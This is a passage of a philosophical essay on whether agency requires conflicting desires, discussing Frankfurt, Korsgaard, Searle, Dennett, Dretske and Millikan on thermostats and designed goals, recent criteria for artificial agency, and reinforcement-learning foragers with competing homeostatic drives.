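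*Agency and Alienation* rejects Velleman's starting point. It argues that we should stop looking for an agent among the workings of the mind and instead recognise her place in the world she lives in. If that is right, we should not look for agency in conflicting desires or in a special desire that judges between them.

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that a movement is a person's action only if it comes from the person as a unified whole, and not from some force within her. She borrows Plato's comparison of the soul to a city, in which appetite makes proposals, reason decides whether to accept them, and spirit carries out the decision. A person unifies herself by governing herself in this way, much as a constitution unites citizens into one city.

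In one of her examples, a student called Jeremy sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk. He goes into a shop for a book that attracts him, but before he finds it he meets a friend, who takes him to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having a beer, in too much pain to study. Jeremy may never have been torn between impulses, since each could have replaced the one before it. His trouble is that he has no principle that lasts from one impulse to the next.

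Jeremy shows that a person may need to unify herself even when her desires don't compete at a given moment. His desires do conflict over the whole evening, since he can't satisfy them all. But Korsgaard traces the need for unity to self-consciousness. She thinks other animals act too, and their instincts give them the unity they need. Human beings can question their impulses, so they have to unify themselves. A person whose impulse had no rival would still face the question of whether to act on it.

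McDonald objects that Korsgaard's approach doesn't adequately explain how people can be responsible for immoral or imprudent actions. If Jeremy's evening wasn't fully his own doing, for example, it is harder to blame him for failing the exam. McDonald suggests that philosophers in Korsgaard's Kantian tradition could base responsibility on Frankfurt's account instead.

### What makes the higher desire one's own?

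Gary Watson raised a problem for Frankfurt's account in 1975. On this account, the unwilling addict sides with abstaining because he has a second-order volition in favour of it. But that volition is itself a desire, and he may have picked it up from disapproving parents and may want to be rid of it. If he needs a third-order desire to make it his own, he will presumably need a fourth-order desire to endorse the third, and so on without end.

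Frankfurt originally answered that a person could end the series by committing himself decisively to a first-order desire. Watson thought it was arbitrary to simply refuse to go higher. As Peeters recounts, Frankfurt replied in 1988 with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who has added a column of figures could go on checking the total forever. But if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, it isn't arbitrary for her to stop. Similarly, a person can stop evaluating his desires when he finds no conflict and expects none.

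In 1992 Frankfurt added that the person must be satisfied with the higher-order desire. He defined satisfaction as a state in which the whole mind has no tendency to change its condition. Since satisfaction is the absence of such a tendency and not a further attitude, it doesn't need a still higher desire to endorse it.

Helm thinks Frankfurt's account makes caring too passive. A person might endorse her desire to help the victims of a distant famine, have no conflicting desire, and still not really care about them. A father whose child has rejected him may still care about the child while wishing he didn't. The account also risks counting the wanton as satisfied, since he has no wish to change. According to Helm, Frankfurt avoids this by requiring the person to reflect on the absence of resistance and endorse it. But that endorsement seems to be another attitude, and Watson could ask what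 makes it the person's own.

Helm's own solution, which doesn't depend on higher levels, is that people care about something when their emotions and desires form a consistent pattern around it. A woman who cares about a project wants it to succeed, fears for it when it is in danger, and gets angry with people who obstruct it. We learn little about what she cares about from an emotion that doesn't fit such a pattern. Scanlon mentions a similar possibility, that desires are ours because of their role in our lives or their relation to our other desires. Michael Bratman thinks desires are ours because of our lasting policies about which desires to treat as reasons, since these policies unify a person's life over time.

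These answers seem more promising than adding another level, because they explain why some attitudes represent where the person stands when others don't. They also don't require conflicting desires. A woman devoted to a single project could show the whole pattern of hope, fear and anger that Helm describes, and have a lasting policy of putting it first.

### What a machine would need

Frankfurt and Velleman were writing about people, but their accounts have implications for machines. The delivery robot takes the route with the highest weighted score for speed and battery charge. On Frankfurt's account it would be a wanton at most, and a more sophisticated routine for choosing between its goals wouldn't change that. To be more than a wanton, it would need something like a standing policy about which of its own motives to act on.

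Suppose the robot gives speed a weight of 40 per cent, and a fault raises this to 90. The ramp now scores 8.4 and the corridor 5.3, so the robot takes the ramp. If it only looks for the highest score, it cannot detect that anything is wrong. But if it also has a policy that speed should not govern its choices when the battery is low, it could detect that speed was governing them and try to correct the weight. If the correction failed, the robot would resemble the unwilling addict, because one of its motives would be moving it to act against its own policy.

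A programmer could easily write a simple monitor of this kind. Whether the policy would be the robot's own depends on how one answers Watson. If a policy belongs to a system just because nothing in the system tends to change it, almost any fixed program could have a policy of its own, which suggests the condition is too weak. Helm's account would require the robot to have emotions about whatever the policy protected. Velleman's would require it to have a motive to act on reasons, which could lead it to question the policy. Frankfurt describes reflection as a division of consciousness, so he might not count a monitor as reflection unless the machine was conscious.

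A robot could in principle meet these conditions with only one goal. If it aimed only to keep its battery charged, and had a policy of letting that goal govern its actions, it would be in the same position as the willing addict. Adding speed as a second goal could create a conflict, but the robot would already have the policy.

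## A thermostat and the goals of designed systems

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it gets warm. If it has a goal, an engineer gave it that goal and the householder chose the temperature. Step 3 of the original argument treats the goals of all machines this way. Before asking whether a machine's desires conflict, we need to know whether a goal from a designer can ever be the machine's own.

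### Three beliefs and one goal

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that even a thermostat could have beliefs. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off at a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy credited it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. He thought it had no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heating was on.

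Searle once asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed and got this list in reply. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle calls McCarthy's claim his favourite exaggeration about computers. McCarthy admitted that he was partly trying to provoke people, but he also thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief or goal to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as were needed to account for the behaviour, so he ascribed none to a stone.

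When McCarthy's house became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. In fact, a valve had stuck. Thinking in terms of beliefs at least gave him two faults to look for, although he conceded that people can understand a simple thermostat well without it.

People who agree that a thermostat has a goal may still disagree about what the goal is. Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that a thermostat desires only to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a certain reading, and has no desire about the room. When sunlight falls on the thermometer, the thermostat cools a room that is already cool. On McCarthy's description, it has acted on a false belief, but on Jebari and Lundborg's, it has done what it desired.

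This affects whether goals conflict. Suppose a room has a heater that comes on below 20 degrees and a cooler that comes on above 18. At 19 degrees they both run. If their goals concern the temperature of the room, at least one of them must fail, but if each has only the goal of sending a signal at the right reading, both succeed. (They would also have to belong to a single agent before this could be a conflict of desires.)

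### Derived goals

The distinction between original goals, which are a thing's own, and derived goals follows one that Searle drew for intentionality in general. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compared a thirsty person, a French sentence that means "I am thirsty", and a lawn that someone calls thirsty. The person's thirst is about water whatever anyone else thinks. The sentence is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way, and the lawn's thirst is a figure of speech.

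On this view, a thermostat has at best a derived goal, which comes from people using it to keep rooms warm. If McCarthy meant that the thermostat itself wants a warm room, Searle would call that desire a figure of speech, like the lawn's thirst. Searle holds that a system has original intentionality only if it has causal powers like those that enable brains to produce minds. He later added that its mental states must be at least potentially conscious.

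Searle also argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his Chinese room argument, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives sensible answers without understanding them. A machine that only ran a program would fail Searle's test even if it had learned its behaviour. But he accepted that an artefact with the right causal powers could think.

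Daniel Dennett denied any deep difference between original and derived intentionality. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour.

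A thermostat barely passes, because we can predict its behavior just as well from the design stance. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank, so little about it ties its goal to warmth. Dennett imagined giving a thermostat more sources of information about the room and more ways to heat it, such as ordering fuel. As its abilities grow, it becomes harder to interpret its states as being about anything but the warmth of that room. He thought human beliefs differ from the thermostat's only in degree.

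In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Dennett applied Searle's distinction to people. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen inside a robot that must find energy and avoid danger for four hundred years. You can't foresee what it will meet, so you let it form its own plans. Searle would have to call the robot's goals derived, because it has them only to preserve you. Dennett argued that human goals are derived by the same reasoning, because natural selection has shaped people to preserve their genes. On this argument, either derived goals can be as real as any others or nobody has real goals.

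Searle can answer that a French sentence gets its meaning from people who mean something by it, whereas natural selection has no intentions to pass on. This is a good objection to calling human desires derived. However, it also implies that a process can shape a creature for a task and leave it with original desires, so being shaped for a task does not make something's goals derived. The remaining difference is that human designers have intentions. But shepherds also had intentions when they bred dogs to want to herd sheep, and although those intentions explain why a sheepdog has the urge to herd, the urge is surely the dog's own.

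### Goals acquired by learning

Sheepdog breeders, however, start with an animal that already has desires. A better comparison for the thermostat is a machine that does the same job but has learned how to do it. Suppose an engineer builds a heating controller with an outdoor sensor. The controller gets a reward of 1 if the room is comfortable at seven in the evening and 0 if it isn't. For each action in each situation, it stores an estimate of the reward, and after each try it moves that estimate halfway towards the reward it received.

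At first every estimate is 0, so the controller acts at random. On three cold afternoons it happens to turn the heating on early, and the room is comfortable by seven. Its estimate for heating early in cold weather rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. On other cold afternoons it waits, the room is too cold, and its estimate for waiting stays at 0. The controller ends up heating early whenever the outdoor reading is low, although the engineer never programmed it to do so.

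Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) helps explain why this might matter. Dretske observed that a soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings has nothing to do with the shattering. He wanted to know when the meaning of an internal state explains what a system does. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The bend indicates the temperature, but it controls the furnace because an engineer knew this and wired it that way. So the bend's meaning explains the thermostat's behaviour only through what the engineer knew and did.

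In an animal that learns, an internal state can come to control a movement because of what the state indicates. Dretske thought that the meaning of the state then explains the animal's behaviour directly. The learning controller seems to meet this condition. Its outdoor reading now controls the furnace because low readings went with cold evenings, and no engineer had to know that. Dretske also held, roughly, that a desire for something is a state that makes getting it rewarding. The case that the controller has a desire is weaker, since the engineer chose what would count as a reward. But animals don't choose what rewards them either, and a child's liking for sugar is still her own even though she was born with it.

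Dretske's emphasis on individual learning has an odd consequence for machines. He thought that a moth that dives when it hears a bat does not do so for a reason of its own. Natural selection explains why such moths exist, but the individual moth inherited its wiring and learned nothing. If a manufacturer copies the trained controller into ten thousand houses and turns off the learning, the copies also inherit their wiring without learning anything. Only the original then acts on what its states mean, even though all the controllers behave identically. One could avoid this conclusion by treating each copy as a continuation of the controller that learned, much as a person keeps her reasons while she sleeps.

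### Goals inherited by copying

Ruth Millikan's account gives copies a stronger claim to having a purpose. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argued that a thing's purpose is, roughly, whatever its predecessors did that explains why they were reproduced. A heart's purpose is therefore to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, and a defective heart has that purpose even if it cannot pump. The moth's reflex has the purpose of escaping bats, whether or not the moth has learned anything.

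A factory keeps making a thermostat model because earlier units kept rooms warm, so the thermostat has a purpose by this standard. A purpose can also come from the designer's intentions, as it must for a one-off invention. The learning process kept the controller's habit of heating early because of its results, so that habit has a purpose too. Copies of the controller inherit this purpose, even if the engineer never thought of it.

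But a heart has a purpose without wanting anything. On Millikan's account, a desire is a representation whose purpose is to help bring about what it represents. She also described simpler states that represent a fact and direct a response at the same time. A hen's food call, for example, both signals that there is food and summons her chicks. The thermostat's bent strip is at best a state of this kind. It contains no separate desire that could combine with different beliefs about the room to produce different acts. The controller has more structure, since its estimates depend on both the situation and the action, but whether any of its states represents a comfortable room as something to achieve is still debatable.

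### Goals that come from staying in existence

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), base goals on the way a system keeps itself going. They set three conditions for agency:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, instead of relying on an observer to say where it begins and ends.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
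- Normativity: it regulates this activity by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

To explain asymmetry, they compare someone who falls off a cliff with someone who dives. Gravity and air resistance govern both bodies for nearly the whole descent. They write *S* for the state of the agent and *E* for the state of its environment. Leaving out some subscripts, the two change together:

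*dS/dt* = *F*(*S*, *E*) and *dE/dt* = *G*(*S*, *E*).

These equations treat the agent and the environment alike, but only the agent changes *p*, one of the conditions of their interaction, at certain moments and by an amount that depends on its own state: Δ*p* = *H*(*S*). The diver uses her muscles to go from solid ground into free fall, while the person who slips does not.

Asymmetry alone is not enough. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but the tremors don't follow any norm of hers. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets one of the kitten's needs, but the cat is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. It constantly rebuilds itself, including its membrane, and will die if it stops, so some surroundings are good or bad for it regardless of how an observer judges them.

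A thermostat fails this test. It doesn't make or repair its parts, and it is no worse off in a cold room. The learning controller fails for the same reasons, even though it gets a reward of 0 when the room is cold. A low reward changes how it behaves next time but does not endanger it. A controller that had to obtain its own electricity would come closer to passing, though people would still have to build and repair it.

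Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to be alive, and uses the enactivist approach to argue that some groups and human-machine systems may be autonomous agents. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) describes agency as organised autonomy, found in systems ranging from protocells, very simple precursors of living cells, to people.

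The account has trouble with goals that don't help an agent survive. A hunger striker acts on a goal of her own that could kill her. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by saying that norms may belong to other self-sustaining forms of life, such as psychological or cultural ones. But if a self-sustaining pattern of habits is enough for an agent to have goals of its own, it is less clear why a machine could not learn such a pattern.

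The five accounts give different answers about the thermostat and the controller:

| Account | What the system needs | Thermostat | Learning controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | causal powers like a brain's | no | no, if it only runs a program |
| Dennett | behaviour that beliefs and desires reliably predict | barely | yes, to a greater degree |
| Dretske | states that control behaviour because of what it learned they indicate | no | probably, but perhaps not its copies |
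| Millikan | a history that gives its states the right purpose | a purpose, but hardly a desire | purposes from learning, perhaps a desire |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | norms that come from maintaining itself | no | no |

More facts about the controller would not settle the matter, because the accounts differ over which facts count. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), distinguishes behavioural approaches, which judge a system by what it does, from architectural ones, which examine its internal organisation. Dennett's approach is mainly behavioural, while those of Searle and of Barandiaran and colleagues are architectural. Dretske and Millikan also need to know a system's history, which can differ between two machines with the same wiring and behaviour. History does seem relevant to some questions, such as whether a part is defective. It is harder to accept that a machine's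 desires could depend entirely on events that have left no trace in it.

### How much the programmer determines

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, considers whether design restricts machines to derived agency, so that whatever a robot does merely extends the agency of the person who built it. He replies to a 1981 argument by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, which runs roughly as follows:

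1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form an intention is to think something like "I shall do this" and endorse it, which requires a first-person perspective.
3. A machine only transforms inputs according to rules, and no amount of information about itself gives it a first-person perspective.
4. So a machine cannot be an agent.

Baker illustrates perspective with Oedipus, who can demand that the killer of Laius be found without realising that he is talking about himself. Knowing every fact about the killer is not the same as thinking "I did it".

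Berkich thinks step 2 is too strict even for people. A caveman who stopped to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping a sabre-toothed tiger might not survive. Berkich prefers Donald Davidson's version of the standard theory of action, which requires only that a favourable attitude towards a result and a belief about how to get it cause the act in the right way. Baker herself later accepted that a dog can dig up a bone from its own point of view without having a concept of itself.

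Against step 3, Berkich argues that Baker pictures programming too narrowly. He compares her machine to a clockwork toy car with notched plastic discs, each of which sent the car along a fixed route. Whoever cut the notches determined everything the car did. But engineers can give a machine sensors, as if the car could detect an obstacle and cut new notches to get round it. They can also let it learn by trial and error, or set up a process that changes programs at random and keeps the successful ones. A program can also write other programs, using information its programmer never had. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received their destinations from Earth, but they mapped the ground and chose their own routes.

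This is a convincing reply to the claim that a machine can only do what its programmer put into it, but it doesn't show that the machine's goals are original. The toy car might learn to cut its own notches, but someone else would still have chosen its destination, just as mission control chose the rovers' destinations. In each case the machine finds its own means to an end it was given. Berkich calls the rovers' intentions the crudest sort and says that showing a computer can have attitudes at all requires further argument.

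Ågerfalk, whom Wong discusses, holds that the agency of digital systems depends on human agency. Wong replies that artificial agents can still act even if their agency is dependent. A soldier who carries out an order also acts, though someone else set the mission's aim. But the soldier presumably has some desire that leads him to obey, and it is still unclear whether the rover had anything comparable.

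### Desires that produce other desires

Jebari and Lundborg follow Dennett in ascribing beliefs and desires to any system, including a machine, when this helps to predict what it does. But they think machines lack a particular kind of desire, which they call productive. A desire is productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations, usually by combining with beliefs to produce new desires. For example, a hungry rabbit that believes there is salad nearby comes to want the salad, and somewhere else its hunger would make it want something different.

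AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, desires only to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. Jebari and Lundborg argue that if it wanted to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play, given the right beliefs about the world. A desire to make as many paperclips as possible is highly productive, though it sounds narrow. A machine with this desire might even come to want to beat AlphaZero at chess, if it believed that winning would lead to more paperclips.

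They use this distinction to argue that a specialised machine cannot turn itself into a general agent just by becoming more intelligent. Someone can confirm a belief that it is raining by looking out of the window, they say, but can't confirm a desire for rain in the same way, so a new desire has to come from an existing one or from an outside influence. However good AlphaZero gets at chess, its desire for a winning position can produce only other desires about chess, such as a desire to move a particular pawn, and not a desire to make paperclips.

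Creatures with broad desires evolved from much simpler ones, which might look like a counterexample. Jebari and Lundborg reply that natural selection was itself an outside influence, a kind of programmer. They therefore can't deny that machines have desires just because machines have programmers. On their view, people could deliberately build a general agent whose productive desires would be as real as a rabbit's.

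The argument depends on how one describes a machine's desires. Jebari and Lundborg consider a robot lawnmower that might learn that sticks jam its blades and come to want to remove the tree that drops them. They answer that such machines really have much narrower desires, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's desire to change direction when it bumps into something. That is plausible for simple robots but less obvious for a machine that pursues one result in many ways. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agents based on language models that can buy a cinema ticket after checking the programme, reading reviews and considering what the user likes. They distinguish such generalist agents from specialists such as AlphaGo. The generalist agents don't refute Jebari and Lundborg, because people set out to make these systems general.

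Productive desires can conflict in more situations. A rabbit's hunger and its fear of foxes can clash in any field, whereas a program that wants to win at both chess and Go has no conflict if it plays one game at a time. But general agency, as Jebari and Lundborg define it, doesn't require conflict. The paperclip machine has one intrinsic desire, and all its other desires are means of satisfying that one. If Jebari and Lundborg are right to count the machine as a general agent, it is a counterexample to the agency reading.

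### Recent criteria for artificial agency

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several lists of what a machine would need to be an agent. If agency required conflicting desires, one might expect these lists to mention conflict. Danielle Swanepoel's "Does Artificial Intelligence Have Agency?" (2021) gives four features, and Leonard Dung's "Understanding Artificial Agency" (2024) describes five dimensions along which systems can differ. Chai and Railton list seven capacities in a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026. Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) gives five criteria for genuine digital agency.

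| Source | Features | Place of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Swanepoel | deliberative self-reflection, awareness of oneself in time, critical awareness of one's environment, ability to violate norms | not listed, though violating a norm may involve it |
| Dung | goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, long-term planning, acting for reasons | not listed |
| Chai and Railton | representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, autonomy | not listed |
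| Sekatskaya | self-preservation, starting actions unprompted, psychological continuity, weak responsiveness to reasons, a stable personality | not listed, but used as evidence |

Swanepoel's fourth feature, the ability to violate norms, comes closest to requiring conflict. A person who breaks a promise to a friend to go to a party may well be torn. But she need not desire to follow a norm, and she can violate one without being in conflict about it. A lifelong rebel, for example, might break rules without regret.

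Chai and Railton contradict the strong reading. They define decision-making as the capacity to select and start behaviour based on relative expected value or other criteria, and the chess program from earlier could meet this definition with its single goal. They also point out that people specify the goals of most AI systems today, while humans and other animals can change even their final goals. They treat getting goals from outside as a fact about current systems, not as part of what agency is.

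Sekatskaya is the only one to give conflict much of a role. Developers tell language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and she notes that these instructions frequently clash. Someone reviewing a friend's mediocre novel can't be both a completely honest critic and a helpful friend, so he has to find a compromise. She argues that fixed rules could not handle such cases, and takes a model's ability to do so as evidence that it responds to reasons. (Whether language models want any of these things is a further question.)

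However, her definition of weak responsiveness to reasons doesn't mention conflict. The agent only has to be able, in some possible situation, to recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. If the heating controller could learn that nobody would be home and leave the heating off, it might show a very modest version of this ability with only one goal. Conflicting instructions can therefore be a useful test of the ability, even though conflict isn't part of it.

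None of these authors set out to test the conflict thesis, so they may have left conflict off their lists without considering it. The lists are still some evidence against the agency reading, because they draw on a wide range of work about agency and describe agents in detail without appealing to rival desires.

### The kinds of design that leave room for desires

Being designed does not by itself rule out having desires. People deliberately bred the sheepdog to have a particular desire, and that desire can still be the dog's own. Even on the stricter accounts, some artefacts could have desires. Searle would accept a machine with the causal powers of a brain, and Barandiaran and colleagues would accept a synthetic system that produced and maintained itself in the right way. *Machine wanting* proposes that every goal-directed system has a small part that moves within a larger field, and that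 the field steers this part, which can stray and return. The article suggests that engineers might simulate such a field on an ordinary computer, but that physical containment may work better and require new hardware.

Some designs seem to rule out desires. An engineer decided in advance how the thermostat's strip would affect the furnace, and her reasons fully explain the arrangement. The thermostat doesn't learn, and nothing that happens is good or bad for it. Saying that it wants a warm room adds nothing to a description of its wiring. The learning controller is a borderline case. On Dretske's account, it can plausibly be said to act on what its own states mean, but a sceptic could reasonably answer that a stored number that rises after a comfortable evening is a desire only in a very weak sense.

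Step 3 of the original argument therefore overlooks an ambiguity. "The designer gave the machine its goals" may mean that she caused it to have them, as breeders caused sheepdogs to want to herd. Or it may mean that the machine has them only in the sense that a French sentence has a meaning. The argument needs the second claim to show that the machine has no goals of its own, but for a machine that learns, the facts about design directly support only the first.

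A machine with desires of its own might still have none that conflict. Suppose the engineer also wants the controller to save energy, so she subtracts 0.2 from its reward whenever it heats early. A comfortable evening with early heating now earns 0.8. She had to weigh warmth against energy use when she chose the penalty, but the controller receives only the total. There would be more reason to say it had two desires if it stored separate estimates for warmth and for energy, and each could affect what it did when the other was absent.

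## A simulated forager with four needs

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues at Princeton University compared two versions of a simulated forager in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022). The forager is a simple artificial animal that needs four resources to keep four internal levels steady. In one version, a single neural network learns from a measure of overall balance. In the other, each need has its own network, which keeps its own estimates. The two versions have the same body and about the same computing power, so comparing them comes close to testing the design reading.

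The forager lives on a square grid, and each resource is most plentiful near a different corner. The resources are unnamed, but we can call them food, water, salt and warmth. The forager starts in the middle and moves one square north, south, east or west at each step. It senses its own level of each resource and the resources on the nearest squares. Each level rises by the amount of that resource on the square the forager enters, and falls by 0.004 at every step. Every level starts at 0.5 and has a target, or set-point, of 5.

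The resources never run out, so a forager that stayed near the water could keep its water level up indefinitely. Its other levels, though, would drop by one unit every 250 steps. Its needs conflict because it can't be in two corners at once. It has a single life of 30,000 steps, so it has to learn while its levels are falling.

### Combining the needs before or after learning

Both versions learn from reductions in drive, a measure of how far the levels are from their set-points. If *d*₁ to *d*₄ are the four distances, the single network's drive is

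*D* = √(*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴ + *d*₃⁴ + *d*₄⁴),

and its reward for a step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it. In the other version, each network applies the same formula to its own need alone. Its drive is therefore √(*d*⁴), or *d*², and the other three needs don't affect its reward.

Suppose the forager is 4 units short of water and 2 short of food, with its other levels at their set-points. Gaining a unit of water would lower the single network's drive from √272 to √97, a reward of about 6.6. Gaining a unit of food would give a reward of only about 0.5. In the four-network version, the water network would get 16 − 9 = 7 for a unit of water, and the food network would get 4 − 1 = 3 for a unit of food. The single network's formula gives the worst shortage much more weight than smaller ones.

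From these rewards, each network learns an action value for every move, which estimates the rewards that will follow. Later rewards count for less, and in these simulations each step of delay halved them. The single network makes the move with the highest value. The four-network forager adds up the values from its networks and makes the move with the highest total, as in this invented example:

| Network | North | South | East | West |
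|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Food | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Salt | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Warmth | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | **9** | 6 |

The forager goes east, although only the salt network rates east highest. If water ran so low that the water network's values doubled, north would total 13 and east 11, so the forager would go north.

### What the Princeton group found

A learner that always makes the move it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so programmers usually add random moves, especially at the start. Dulberg and colleagues began with entirely random moves and reduced them to 1 per cent over a period that ranged from one step to 10,000. The single network did better when this period was longer. The four-network forager did about equally well whatever the period, and with a one-step period it matched or beat the best single networks.

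The researchers' explanation is that when the forager exploits what one network has learned, it also explores on behalf of the others. When food is short, the food network's values dominate the total, and the forager heads for the food corner. The water network learns from the same journey, which may cross squares that its own values would never have led the forager to. Once the food level recovers, another network's values dominate and the forager goes somewhere else. A forager with a single network also moves around as its needs change, but if that network wrongly gives a move a low value, there are no other networks' values to offset the mistake.

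In another experiment, the researchers fixed one level at 20 halfway through the forager's life, higher than either version had ever experienced. The four-network forager kept its other three levels steady, while the single-network forager's other levels went off target and did not clearly recover. The graphs show averages over 50 runs of each version.

The reward formula may account for much of this difference. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its set-point, which adds 15⁴, or 50,625, under the square root. If the forager goes from 2 units short of food to 1 unit short, the single network's reward is √50,641 − √50,626, or about 0.03. It would have been 3 with the other needs satisfied, and the food network in the other version still gets 3. So the single network may have neglected its other needs because meeting them brought almost no reward. A fairer comparison would be a single network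 rewarded for reducing *d*₁² + *d*₂² + *d*₃² + *d*₄², because the stuck level wouldn't affect its reward for food. The 2022 paper doesn't include one.

Under normal conditions, the single network also learned to meet its needs. Over ten runs at each of several set-points, it reliably brought its levels to just below the target. The four-network version was faster and needed less help, but the task didn't require four networks.

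These were small networks on a toy problem. The group's fuller version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to changing environments and larger numbers of needs, and the advantages persisted. Its analysis attributed them to built-in exploration and more efficient representation. Efficient representation matters because, as *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains, the computational burden on a standard learner grows exponentially with the number of variables it tracks. With ten possible levels for each of four needs, there are 10,000 combinations, whereas a network that attends only to food has to learn about only ten levels. But in the 2022 simulations every network received all four levels, so it had to learn which ones to ignore.

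### A sum decides in both

Both versions of the forager have conflicting needs and settle the conflict by combining numbers. The single network's reward combines the needs before the network learns anything, while the other version combines them when it chooses a move. The experiment therefore compared settling the conflict at two different stages. It cannot support the strong reading because it included no agent without conflicting needs. It supports the design reading only in the sense that keeping goals separate for longer can help an agent learn.

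The four-network forager also uses a common scale, because adding the action values makes a point of water worth exactly as much as a point of food. Doubts about whether one number can express everything an agent wants therefore apply in a similar way to this total.

Adding values can also mislead a forager, because each network may learn values that assume it will control all later moves. Suppose a forager can wait, and each of its four resources is one step away in a different direction. Each network gets a reward of 1 when the forager first reaches its resource, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. The food network values a step towards the food at 1 and waiting at 0.9, which assumes the forager will go to the food next. The other three networks value the step towards the food at 0.81, since their resources would then be two steps away. So going to the food totals 1 + 3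 × 0.81 = 3.43, but waiting totals 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The totals are the same for every direction, so the forager waits at every step.

This forager starves like Buridan's donkey, although a network trained on the total reward would collect the four resources in turn. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions a formal analysis from 2017 that named the problem the attractor phenomenon. It probably helped the Princeton forager that it couldn't wait and that its needs kept changing. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars, whose method the Princeton group adapted, had already shown that adding separately learned values doesn't guarantee the best behaviour. According to *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), splitting up the reward has nevertheless worked well in practice.

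One remedy is to have each network learn from the move the whole forager will actually make next. The food network would then no longer be trained as if a wait led to food. But as *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) points out, networks trained this way can produce the same behaviour as one network trained on the sum of the rewards. An engineer could still see from the separate networks which need favoured which move, but the forager would behave as if it had a single measure of success. This is awkward for a defender of the design reading, because the networks conflict most clearly when each is trained on false assumptions about what the others will do.

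### How animals choose between needs

Real animals also have to meet several needs with one body. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* describes how cells in the hypothalamus signal hunger, making foraging more attractive and play less so. In 1975, the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that the systems behind feeding, drinking and other activities must converge on a "final common path", since an animal can't do incompatible things at once. The activities can compete there only if the animal has some common measure of their urgency.

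The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure is this common currency. In an experiment that he published with K. G. Johnson in 1983, rats with plain food in a warm shelter still ran through freezing air to reach tastier food. Cabanac's idea explains how a rat could weigh taste against cold, which have no physical unit in common. (Whether needs are the basis of feeling in general is a further question.)

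However, an animal can make such trade-offs without giving each option a value. The rat might have learned to run out for the tasty food and turn back if its feet got too cold. Dulberg and colleagues say it is unclear whether the brain uses a common currency. They cite a 2021 article by the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv, who argued that animals could learn directly what to do, and that brain activity that seems to track value may have other explanations. If Hayden and Niv are right, adding up action values is no better a model of the brain than combining the rewards.

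Many neuroscientists think the basal ganglia, the deep brain structures mentioned earlier in connection with robots, help to select one action from several. Jaskir and Frank, in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, describe models in which the cortex proposes actions and two opposed pathways in the basal ganglia assess them. One pathway learns the benefits of an action, *G*, and the other learns its costs, *N*. Leaving out a factor that sets how consistently the model picks the best option, the value of an action is

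(1 + *ρ*) × *G* − (1 − *ρ*) × *N*,

where *ρ* depends on the level of the brain chemical dopamine.

Suppose a risky action has a *G* of 8 and an *N* of 5, and a safe one has a *G* of 4 and an *N* of 2. When *ρ* is 0, the risky action is worth 3 and the safe one 2. If a drop in dopamine lowers *ρ* to −0.5, they are worth −3.5 and −1, so the model now favours the safe action. Jaskir and Frank's own version adjusts *ρ* according to how rewarding the surroundings have been. In their simulations, it explored and chose better than several standard learning programs, especially when rewards were rare and there were many actions to choose from.

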